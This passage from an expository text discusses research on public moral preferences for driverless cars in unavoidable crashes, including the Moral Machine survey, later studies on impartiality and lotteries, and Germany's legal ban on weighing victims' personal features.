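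d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

where a₁ and b₁ are the countries' z-scores on the first factor, and so on.

A computer program started with every country in its own group. At each step, it merged the two groups whose combination would increase the variation within groups the least, a procedure called Ward's method. The mergers form a tree with three main branches.

The researchers named the branches Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western branch contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern branch includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch contains Latin America, France and several places with ties to France. The names are approximate, since Hungary and Mongolia are in the Southern branch while Spain is in the Western one.

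The preference for sparing the young and people of higher status was much weaker in the Eastern countries and much stronger in the Southern ones. Southern respondents also had a particularly strong preference for sparing women and fit people, but a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. All three groups had a similar, moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally.

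Z-scores are relative, so they can make small differences look large. In most countries the age effect was between about 0.4 and 0.6, which means respondents spared the young roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Countries differed in how strongly their respondents favoured the young, but in very few were respondents close to indifferent. The number of groups is also a choice, because the tree can be cut at any level. When the researchers divided it into nine groups and compared these with an existing cultural map, about 59 per cent of countries belonged to the most common cultural category in their group, a much better match than random groupings produced.

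### Individualism, law and inequality

Another way to compare countries is to rank them by the strength of one preference, such as the preference for the young, which gives a *preference gradient*. Awad and colleagues used Spearman's ρ to compare several of these gradients with rankings of countries on other measures. Spearman's ρ is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

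| Feature of the country | Preference | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Larger group | 0.50 |
| Individualism | Younger people | 0.43 |
| Rule of law | People crossing legally | 0.30 |
| Rule of law | People of higher status | −0.30 |
| Economic inequality | People of higher status | 0.41 |

Individualistic cultures emphasise personal freedom, while collectivist cultures emphasise belonging to a group and respecting older relatives. The researchers think this respect explains why collectivist countries favoured the young less. Their measure of individualism came from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who relied largely on surveys of IBM employees, so it may not represent whole populations either.

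The rule-of-law measure covers people's confidence in the courts, police and contracts. The researchers suggest that people who live with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and so judge it less harshly. But the differences are small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law goes with a 0.034 increase in the legality effect, which shifts fewer than two choices in a hundred.

People in unequal countries may come to accept inequality and then treat rich and poor unequally on the website. Awad and colleagues also suggest that richer people were overrepresented among their respondents, especially in unequal countries. If so, the correlation may partly reflect wealthy users favouring people like themselves. Correlations between countries cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they do not show whether the individuals who accept inequality are the ones who spare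 executives.

### Who took part

The respondents were volunteers who found the website, often because somebody had shared it. Around 70 per cent of those who answered the optional questionnaire were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The huge sample makes the estimate of the age effect very precise, with a standard error of 0.0008, but it does not correct for who decided to visit.

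Awad and colleagues reply that recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been almost impossible, especially with nine factors to test. They add that their results fit known cultural and economic differences, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. This is good evidence that the website measured something real about its users, but weaker evidence about everyone else. The correlation with inequality might also result from who took part.

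The researchers also tested whether the make-up of the sample affected the results. Among the 492,921 users whose questionnaires they analysed, all nine preferences ran in the same direction for men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people. For example, men also preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did.

For the United States, the researchers also reweighted the answers to match the census by age, gender, income and education. If women are 30 per cent of a sample but 50 per cent of the population, for example, each woman's answer counts 50/30, or about 1.67 times, and each man's counts 50/70, or about 0.71 times. The five strongest effects changed little and kept their order. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. The method assumes that people who visited the website think like people of the same age, gender, income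 and education who did not, which the researchers admit may be false.

The researchers add that their respondents resemble the internet users most likely to buy driverless cars first, so the data may help manufacturers predict their customers' reactions. But driverless cars also endanger people who will never buy one, and elderly pedestrians, who lose most from a preference for sparing the young, were among the least likely to take part. The researchers advise policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

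Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) put some of the same dilemmas to about 2,000 paid participants in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. In one, a car with no traffic light ahead is heading for a criminal, and swerving would kill a dog. On the Moral Machine, 44 per cent of respondents saved the criminal, compared with 68 per cent of the paid participants. When a homeless person was in the criminal's place, the figures were 75 and 84 per cent. Both groups saved the criminal less often than the homeless person, but only the website's visitors usually chose the dog over the criminal. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the paid participants also saw a different mix of scenarios and had to pass attention checks. The general pattern seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

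### What the averages hide

The average effect for age combines scenarios in which children cross legally with others in which they cross against a red light. Awad and colleagues published some separate results for legal and illegal crossing, but Agrawal and colleagues looked for more complicated combinations in about 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

They began with a simple model that gives each type of character a value, adds up the values on each side, and adjusts the total for swerving and illegal crossing:

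v(side) = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here uᵢ is the value of a character of type i, and lᵢ is how many of them are on that side. The term fₘ is 1 if a principle, such as a penalty for crossing illegally, applies to that side and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. The model then predicts the probability that respondents save the left-hand side:

P(left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

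This probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding an identical adult to each side doesn't change it.

The researchers looked for the model's mistakes by comparing it with a neural network, a program that can learn complicated patterns without being given the principles. Comparing the model directly with the raw answers would have been misleading, because the biggest discrepancies were often noise. In one scenario, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar scenarios, between 11 and 26 per cent chose to kill the people. The network had learned from all the scenarios and correctly treated the outlier as an error.

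One of the model's real mistakes concerned children who cross illegally. The table gives the percentage of Moral Machine respondents who saved a girl rather than an old woman. In half the columns, the girl and the old woman each have another woman beside them. When the girl's side has a red light, the old woman's side has a green one, and vice versa.

| Girl's light | Car heading for girl, no companions | Car heading for girl, with companions | Car heading for old woman, no companions | Car heading for old woman, with companions |
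|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 89 | 87 | 94 | 93 |
| No light | 84 | 81 | 93 | 92 |
| Red | 66 | 53 | 72 | 61 |

When the light was green or there was no light, the companions made little difference, as the model predicts. When the light was red, they lowered the girl's chances by 11 to 13 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people don't hold a child responsible for crossing illegally but do blame an adult who crosses with her. In their own experiment, three of the four differences they predicted for illegal crossing were statistically significant, though all were smaller than on the website.

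Across the table, the proportion saving the girl's side ranges from 94 per cent to 53 per cent, equivalent to effects of 0.88 and 0.06 on the AMCE scale, even though the ages of the girl and the old woman are the same in every case. A manufacturer who gave age a fixed weight based on the average of 0.49 would badly misrepresent what respondents wanted when children crossed illegally.

The reanalysis also found that respondents judged ambiguous situations differently depending on who was in danger. When a car with no traffic light ahead was heading for a man and could swerve into a woman, respondents saved the man only 19 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 39 per cent across the legal and illegal cases. When the car was heading for the woman instead, they saved her 51 per cent of the time, close to the corresponding average of 50. Choices between athletes and large people showed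 a similar pattern. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that respondents gave the person they preferred the benefit of the doubt and assumed that the other was probably at fault.

The simple model predicted 75.6 per cent of individual choices correctly. Adding many combinations of age, status, legality and the car's direction raised this to 76.8 per cent, the same as the neural network. A few simple principles therefore explain most of what can be predicted. The combinations matter most in particular cases, such as a girl and a woman crossing on red, where the simple principles fail badly.

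Averages also hide disagreement between people. If respondents spare the young 74.5 per cent of the time, that could mean that about three-quarters of them always do so and the rest never do, or that everybody does so in about three scenarios out of four. The AMCE is the same in both cases, but in the first, a car that always spares the young always acts against the choice of the same quarter of the population.

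*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses Moral Machine answers to estimate a separate set of preferences for each of 1.3 million users, then combines them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how often each of two groups gets its way when they disagree and everyone's preferences are averaged.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people give the younger person an advantage of 1, and 40 per cent give the older person an advantage of 1. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of the young, so the car always spares the younger person when only age differs. If the minority exaggerates and claims an advantage of 2, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the car always spares the older person. A weighted lottery like the one proposed for David's drug would spare the older person four times in ten, and nobody could change those odds by exaggerating.

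## What people choose when equal treatment is an option

Some Moral Machine users may have spared women or executives only because they had to choose whom to spare. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* by giving people a third option, to treat both sides equally.

### Adding a third answer

Their first study had 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. Participants answered eight plain questions about how to program driverless cars instead of looking at illustrated crashes. There was one question for each Moral Machine factor except the choice between humans and pets. The researchers randomly split participants into two groups. One had to choose, for example, between killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The other could also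 choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

When people could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent saved women. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9 per cent did so. People were assigned to the two versions at random, so the two groups presumably held similar views. Most of those who saved women would probably have preferred the car to ignore gender.

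The 87.7 per cent figure also shows that a forced choice reveals little about how strong a preference is. When gender is the only difference between the groups, even a slight preference is enough to settle the answer. Moral Machine users spared women only about 56 per cent of the time, because other differences, such as crossing on a red light, could outweigh that preference.

The third answer did not mention killing, so some people may have thought nobody would die if they chose it. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for a second study, of 843 Americans, to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering features such as gender. The table compares the results. The figures for age and number come from Bigman and Gray's supplement, as reported by Paulo and colleagues.

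| Feature | Two answers only | Chose equal treatment, first study | Chose equal treatment, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number | 99.6% save the larger group | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the second study, 88.8 per cent also wanted cars to ignore fitness and 84.7 per cent wanted them to ignore social status. Legality was the exception, since 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Many people apparently regard a pedestrian's conduct differently from traits such as fitness or social status.

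The answers about number are hard to interpret. Some of the 39.7 per cent who wanted equal treatment in the first study may have agreed with Taurek that one person should have the same chance of being saved as five. Others may have meant that every life has equal value, which was Parfit's reason for saving the five. The share fell by more than half in the second study, so probably only a minority of the 39.7 per cent held Taurek's view.

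In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two driverless cars to allow on the road. One car used only structural features, and the other also used personal features. Of the participants, 89.9 per cent chose the first car. However, someone who wanted cars to protect children but not executives had to accept both policies or neither. The result is good evidence that people reject the preferences suggested by the Moral Machine averages as a package, but it is little evidence about how they view age by itself.

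Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes users choose between black and white pedestrians. The averages might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They think average preferences about gender, age and status don't show what the public wants either. The comparison is weakest for age, because a person's age changes over a lifetime.

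### The Moral Machine researchers' reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the third answer. They suggested that it would be equally accurate to say the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They also noted that on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in Bigman and Gray's second study than in the first. Support fell by 16 points for age but by only five for gender. The change of wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study used workers from an online marketplace rather than a sample resembling the population.

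Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users could ignore age, because every scenario involved at least one other factor. If everyone had always kept the car on course, for example, the age effect would have been about zero instead of 0.49, because the software varied the scenarios at random. This shows that most users let age influence them, but not that they thought it should, since the website never suggested that they could disregard it.

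The researchers had better evidence in data they had not yet published. After the 13 scenarios, users could volunteer to explain their decisions and see a page with nine sliders. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could put it in the middle to treat the two alike. Each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the user's decisions. More than 99 per cent of the users who saw the page, 585,531 in all, moved at least one slider.

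Users' final settings still favoured humans over pets, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, where preferences had also been weak in the scenarios. Status was the only factor for which the two methods gave clearly different results. Users had spared executives over homeless people in the scenarios, but their most common slider setting was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues concluded that the scenarios may have revealed a bias that users would be unhappy to see cars act on.

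Paulo and colleagues suspect that some users left the sliders near their starting positions to avoid contradicting their earlier decisions. Awad and colleagues had tried to address this by separately analysing the sliders that users had moved, and they found the same pattern. But a user who moves a slider a short way may still be trying to stay consistent. That wish would have kept the age slider towards the young, which weakens the evidence about age. Users chose equality on status even though their sliders had started elsewhere, so the evidence there is stronger.

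Awad and colleagues leave open whether people have one stable set of preferences that the two methods measure differently, or several unsettled preferences that conflict. A simpler possibility is that some respondents want to save the child in one particular crash without wanting every car to follow a rule of saving children. Bigman and Gray asked about the rule, while the Moral Machine showed people one crash at a time.

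### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara studied how angry people would be at different ways of programming self-driving cars. According to the summary in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), participants were morally outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when they did not favour that group. Cars that chose their victims at random caused less outrage.

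This matters to a manufacturer because most people in a survey can favor a rule that still causes a scandal after a crash. Less outrage at random killing means only that people dislike deliberate discrimination more, not that they like random killing.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, gave people a direct choice between randomising and saving the larger group. They also ran one of the few experiments in this field in which participants lost real money. Students at a German university did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70, about an hour's pay for a student assistant. The researchers then put them into groups of four and chose one person in each group to decide who would lose their earnings. The decider could take the money from one person, take it from the two others, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability.

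Of the 50 deciders, 48 per cent took the money from one person and 46 per cent let the computer choose. Another 52 students made the same decision hypothetically, knowing that everyone would be paid, and 55.8 per cent of them chose to take one person's money while 34.6 per cent chose to randomise. Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people find randomising more appealing when the harm is real. But with about 50 people in each condition, a difference of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show that a large minority will randomise even when real money is at stake and one option plainly harms fewer people.

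Those who randomised might have wanted to avoid responsibility rather than to be fair, although they knew from the instructions that they would learn who had lost the money. The researchers also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the three kinds of decider according to how moral each decision was. Half gave the most points to the person who randomised, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to the person who took money from only one participant. Many people therefore consider randomising morally right, but this doesn't show why any particular decider randomised.

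The researchers then presented two fatal cases to Americans. In the first, an empty driverless car had to kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Of 389 respondents, 67.6 per cent chose to kill the one and 30.6 per cent chose to randomise.

The second case was a scarcity dilemma from the COVID-19 pandemic. An algorithm had to send the only available specialist to one of two patients, and the other would die. One patient was 50 and had a 75 per cent chance of surviving with treatment, while the other was 59 and had an 85 per cent chance. If survivors could expect to live to 80, treating the younger patient would save an average of 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 years of life, compared with 0.85 × 21 = 17.85 for the older. But treating the older patient would be more likely to save a life. Of 372 respondents, 51.1 per cent chose to randomise, 32 per cent chose to treat the older patient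 and 16.9 per cent chose to treat the younger.

Lotteries were therefore more popular when it was unclear which choice would do the most good. But the first case involved killing and the second failing to save, and the pandemic was still going on, so the experiment cannot isolate the reason for the difference. Among those who did not randomise, almost twice as many preferred the older patient as the younger one, so the older patient's ten-point advantage in the chance of survival apparently outweighed the nine-year difference in age.

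People may also judge a lottery to be fair without wanting one. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, but slightly more preferred decisions based on ethical rules. People might accept a lottery more easily when their own life is at risk. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers choosing at random whether to protect a machine's user or other people, as a compromise for buyers who approve of cars that minimise deaths but do not want to own one. These buyers may be more willing to buy a car that sometimes protects its passenger than one that never does.

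### Impartiality and decision rules

Asking a car to treat a man and a woman equally does not specify what it should do. Paulo and colleagues argue that respondents who ask for this want impartiality, as the philosopher Bernard Gert defined it, and that the car also needs a decision rule.

Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. If the car's rule is to stay on course, the woman is certain to die. If it chooses at random, each has an even chance of dying. It could also alternate, killing the person in its path in one accident and swerving in the next, or it could always swerve to the right. All of these rules are impartial because none refers to gender, but they do not all give the man and the woman equal chances.

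Her death may still seem fair if she was in the car's path by pure luck, as Scanlon's objection to lotteries implies. But some groups are more likely than others to be in a car's path. Suppose an old man takes 12 seconds to cross a road and a young man takes eight. The old man spends 50 per cent longer in front of the traffic, so he is more likely to be in the path of a car that stays on course, even though its program never considers his age.

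Paulo and colleagues define impartiality narrowly, as ignoring every personal difference. A broader definition would require ignoring only the morally irrelevant ones. Someone who would rather save a doctor than a criminal might then claim to be impartial, on the grounds that doctors do more good. But people would have to agree on which differences are relevant, and they already disagree about that.

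Another example shows why one decision rule may not be enough. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it stays on course, both will die. If it swerves left, only the child will die, and if it swerves right, only the mother will die.

| Decision rule | Result | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | Both die | 2 |
| Choose at random among all three paths | The child, the mother or both die, with equal probability | 1⅓ |
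| Save as many lives as possible | The car swerves, but the rule does not say which way | 1 |
| Save as many as possible, then choose at random | The child or the mother dies, with equal probability | 1 |

Staying on course is impartial but kills both people when one could be saved. Choosing at random among all three paths also kills both a third of the time, and gives each person a two in three chance of dying. The last rule reduces that chance to one in two by excluding the path that kills both before choosing at random between the other two. It is based on the number of deaths, not the victims' ages.

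Paulo and colleagues surveyed 102 people in November 2023 to find out which rules people prefer. The three dilemmas were between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant saw each dilemma three times, with three possible answers each time. The first two were always to kill one person or the other. The third was a different impartial rule each time, either to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate. Every answer made it clear that somebody would die.

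Each dilemma therefore received 306 answers. Participants chose the impartial rule in 89.5 per cent of the answers about gender, 73.5 per cent of those about status and 41.2 per cent of those about age. In the other 58.8 per cent of answers about age, they saved the child. Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule. Participants chose it 76.1 per cent of the time when it was available, compared with 67 per cent for choosing at random and 61.1 per cent for alternating.

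Staying on course may be popular because it does not feel like a decision to kill anyone. *To Crash or Swerve?*, an article in the trade magazine Lab Manager, describes a similar result from other research, in which people generally found it morally acceptable for a driverless car to stay in its lane, even when swerving would have reduced the expected harm. The rule also has the practical advantage that the car does not need to know anything about the people on either side.

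This seems to conflict with the Moral Machine, where staying on course had the weakest effect of the nine factors, but there it competed with factors such as age and the number of deaths. In the survey by Paulo and colleagues, one person would die whatever the car did, and staying on course was a way to avoid choosing by age, gender or status. People may consider staying on course a good way to break a tie but a poor reason to let three people die instead of one. The survey had no dilemma with unequal numbers, so it did not test this.

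### Which preferences depend on the wording

The preference for saving the larger group appears with every method, but a sizeable minority would rather leave the choice to chance. Most participants chose to save the larger group in both of Bigman and Gray's studies that offered equal treatment, and the preference remained strong when people answered with sliders. In the case of the empty car, about two-thirds of Americans chose it over a lottery. In the German experiment with real money, only one more person chose to save the larger group than chose to randomise.

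Hardly anyone wants cars to consider gender when equal treatment is an option. Most people also reject using status, although less firmly when the choice is between a doctor and a homeless person. Some people may have been thinking of the patients the doctor could treat. Results for legality are mixed. A slight majority in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to spare people who obeyed the law, and the sliders showed a stronger preference, but equal treatment was the most common answer in the first study.

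Preferences about age depend most on how researchers ask. When equal treatment was an option, 22.2 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted to save children over the elderly, as did 38.8 per cent in the second. In the survey by Paulo and colleagues, 58.8 per cent of answers favoured children. They think this may be because their participants had to accept a specific rule, such as alternating between victims, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants could endorse equality without saying what it meant. Approving of equal treatment for a child and an old man is easier than approving of a car that stays on course and kills the child. The samples also differed, and Paulo and colleagues had only 102 participants, so their figure could be wrong by several percentage points.

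However, the direction of the preference hardly changes. Only 0.5 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted to save the elderly over children when they could choose equal treatment instead. It is still uncertain how many of those who feel more strongly about a child's death want a car to act on that feeling. The evidence comes mainly from the United States, Britain and Germany, and on the Moral Machine the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group of countries.

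## The German rule against weighing personal features

German law forbids a driverless car's program from choosing a victim by age, gender or health when the car cannot avoid endangering somebody's life. The rule comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, car company executives, the head of a consumer federation and a Catholic bishop. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it.

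### What the commission proposed

Most of the commission's 20 rules concern matters such as licensing, liability and data. Under rule 5, cars and roads should prevent dilemmas from arising, and rules 7 to 9 cover the crashes that remain.

Rule 7 puts people before animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if that prevents injury to a person. The commission knew this could go wrong, because a collision that damages only property might indirectly hurt people by causing an oil spill or cutting off a city's electricity. But cars cannot yet predict such consequences, so the commission preferred a simple rule that works in most cases.

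Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought these choices depend too much on the situation for anyone to program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse the driver afterwards, once it knows the circumstances. The commission doubted that a programmer could turn such judgements into instructions beforehand.

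Rule 9 nevertheless strictly prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on weighing personal features requires impartiality but does not provide a rule for deciding. The parts about offsetting victims against one another and reducing injuries are hard to reconcile, and the commission's members did not fully agree on how to reconcile them.

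### The 2021 law

According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, in August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement the rules. Its bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), followed in March 2021 and became law that July. The law added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section covers driverless vehicles, such as shuttle buses on fixed routes, in areas the authorities have approved.

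Each vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it has to damage one thing or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. And if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh the lives further based on personal features ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

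The government's explanatory notes give age, gender and constitution only as examples of personal features. Social status, which the commission's list omits, would therefore presumably count too.

Section 1e leaves out the rest of rule 9, including what it says about offsetting victims and reducing the number of injuries. It also does not repeat the commission's ban on sacrificing people who are not involved in traffic, although a car must refuse a manoeuvre ordered by its human supervisor if that would endanger road users or bystanders. The government argued that lawmakers could not assess every possible dilemma in advance, and that a general framework for programmers was more suitable. It added that any such framework must respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life.

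### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The Federal Constitutional Court had interpreted those guarantees in a case about hijacked planes. Germany had passed a law after the attacks of September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a small aircraft. The law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane, but only if somebody was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, all frequent flyers, challenged the law.

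The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void for two reasons. The constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this kind of emergency, and the law would have let the state kill innocent passengers and crew. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that the state would be treating these people as "mere objects" of an operation to rescue others.

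Some defenders of the law had argued that the passengers would die anyway. The judges replied that the constitution protects life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live. They also held that dignity does not depend on someone's characteristics, accomplishments or social status. Both points make it hard to argue that a German law could value a pensioner's life less than a child's because the pensioner has fewer years left.

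The judges had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because the attackers had created the danger and could end it at any time by giving up their plan. So the constitution allows the state to consider responsibility in some cases, though a pedestrian who crosses on a red light is very different from a hijacker.

The ruling seems to forbid sacrificing a few people to save many. The commission accepted that lawmakers should follow it, but noted that lawyers and philosophers dispute it. The commission also distinguished the car from the plane, because nobody knows who will be in a crash when a programmer writes the car's software. If the software reduces every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people the car later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's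 risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

This argument resembles Taurek's about the islanders who share a ship. Its weakness is that parliament also passed the aviation law before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Someone who flew twice a year and worked in a tall building might have been safer with the law. Yet the judges called it an "unrealistic fiction" that passengers consent to being shot down. So not knowing who the victims will be is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

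A better distinction may be that the minister would have decided to kill the people on one particular plane, whereas a car follows a general program and nobody decides at the time. But a law requiring cars to swerve into one person to save three would still be the state's choice. Parliament avoided that problem by leaving numbers out of section 1e.

### A child against a pensioner

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a child or a pensioner. Under section 1e, the program may not favour the child for being young or the pensioner for being frail. The manufacturer must still pick an impartial rule, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

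The ban covers only situations in which the car cannot avoid endangering someone's life, so a car may still take extra care around children beforehand. The 2022 ordinance that fills in the details of the law, reproduced on the website Verkehrslexikon, requires cars to recognise places such as school surroundings and adjust their speed. Driving slowly past a school protects children without making a pensioner more likely to be hit.

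The rule is harder to apply when a program predicts injuries. The commission suggested that a program could prefer an injury to a death. But the same impact may bruise a child and kill an 85-year-old, so a program that considers frailty when it estimates injuries will tend to steer towards the sturdier person. This would protect old people rather than discount their lives, but it would still use a personal feature to decide who is hit. The safest reading of the law is that the car should estimate severity from speed and angle and ignore the person's age.

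### One person against three

Now suppose three people are standing in the road and a fourth is on the pavement, safe unless the car swerves. The commission said it is always wrong for an autonomous vehicle to kill someone and refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, so by its view the car should not swerve.

If a lorry blocks the road ahead and the car must go left into one person or right into three, all four are already in danger. The commission thought it might be reasonable here to require the car to take the path that would kill the fewest people, but its members could not reach a consensus and recommended further study.

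The law does not settle the matter either. The number of people is a structural feature, so the ban on personal features does not apply to it. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce harm requires saving the three. An opponent could reply that the constitution forbids weighing lives against each other and that Parliament cannot have meant to permit it.

Much depends on the commission's condition that the program must reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure". Suppose a car must hit either one person or three, and is equally likely to be heading for the one or the three. If cars always stay on course, each person has a 50 per cent chance of being hit. If cars always spare the three, someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25 per cent chance. But a person who always walks alone is then certain to be hit in such a crash, while someone who always walks in a group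 of three is never hit.

The rule halves the average risk but doubles the risk to someone walking alone, so the commission's condition, taken literally, would forbid it. A looser condition, that the rule must make nearly everyone safer over a lifetime of using the roads, would allow it. The looser condition seems more sensible, since few people always walk alone and hardly any safety measure helps everybody equally. Compulsory vaccination also fails the literal condition, because some people are more likely than others to suffer side effects.

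### A passenger against a bystander

The commission discussed a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff or risk killing the children. If the car drives itself, the programmer has already made that choice. The commission worried that people would no longer decide for themselves in matters of life and death, even if the programmer's answer was morally correct.

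It did not want the law to require passengers to sacrifice themselves, but it also said that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not. These principles conflict in the hillside case. Staying on the road would sacrifice the children to save the passenger, and driving over the cliff would sacrifice the passenger without their consent.

The 2022 ordinance is clearer. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it may not treat protecting those people as less important. This rules out selling a car that always puts its passengers first, the kind that people in Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's surveys were most willing to buy. The car may still treat both sides alike, and the wording also seems to allow it to put the bystander first.

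The ordinance also protects more people than the commission's principle, which covers those who did nothing to create the risk, such as a pedestrian on the pavement. That principle would not clearly protect a motorist in the next lane, who helped create the risk. The ordinance covers other road users as well as bystanders, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a cyclist, or a child on the back seat of a robotaxi, is "involved" in creating the risks of traffic.

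### Whether a majority should change the rule

The Moral Machine's users strongly preferred to spare the young, but when people in Bigman and Gray's studies could choose equal treatment, fewer than two-fifths chose to favor the young. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

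A car that chooses whom to hit by age could also provoke a backlash. Many people will see a terrible accident if a car stays on course and hits a child, but a deliberate killing if it swerves into a pensioner because the pensioner is old. De Freitas and Cikara found that deliberate discrimination causes more outrage than random choice, which suggests that the German rule may be easier to defend after a crash than the surveys imply.

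Bonnefon, quoted by Paulo and colleagues, gave another reason for listening to the public. He saw nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed". This is a good argument on whether the number of victims should count, because the commission was divided on that, but it is weaker on age, which the commission ruled out without reservation.

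Harris attacks the whole Moral Machine project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He cites an English case from 1884 in which the court rejected a plea of necessity from two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy. He also cites the case of conjoined twins in Manchester, whom surgeons separated, knowing the weaker one would die, only after judges had examined the case at length. Harris thinks a mature democracy owes innocent people this kind of care before it imposes death on them. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, whereas the Moral Machine collects "ill informed, unconsidered preferences" as if from a computer game.

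Paulo and colleagues reply that a preference is not immoral just because it conflicts with the law, since the conflict could equally mean that the law should change. They also point out that the sailors and the surgeons dealt with single emergencies, while rules for cars will govern a whole class of accidents. Harris is right about the quality of the answers, though, because a visitor who clicks through 13 pictures has not heard the case for sparing the pensioner. KQED reported that even Rahwan, one of the survey's designers, urged extreme caution in using the results because the respondents were not a representative sample. Better surveys and public debates could fix both problems while still taking public opinion into account.

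Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose a middle course in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (2021). Policymakers would collect data on public attitudes and then look for a policy that fits both them and defensible ethical principles, revising each in light of the other. Public attitudes would count for more where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is a consensus.

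On this approach, policymakers could dismiss the public's preference for saving executives over homeless people, because hardly any ethical theory supports it. They could let its preference for saving more lives influence the law, since philosophers and members of the German commission are divided over whether the number of lives should matter. Age is harder because the fair innings argument supports sparing the young, but the claim that everyone has an equal stake in the rest of their life counts against it.

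Paulo and colleagues suggest being wary of majorities whose preferences target an identifiable minority. Their example is a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes to save the elderly rather than the young. A vote to spare children would also burden a minority, pensioners, although most voters would expect to be pensioners one day. That makes the vote less unfair than one against an ethnic minority, but it does not help those who are already old.

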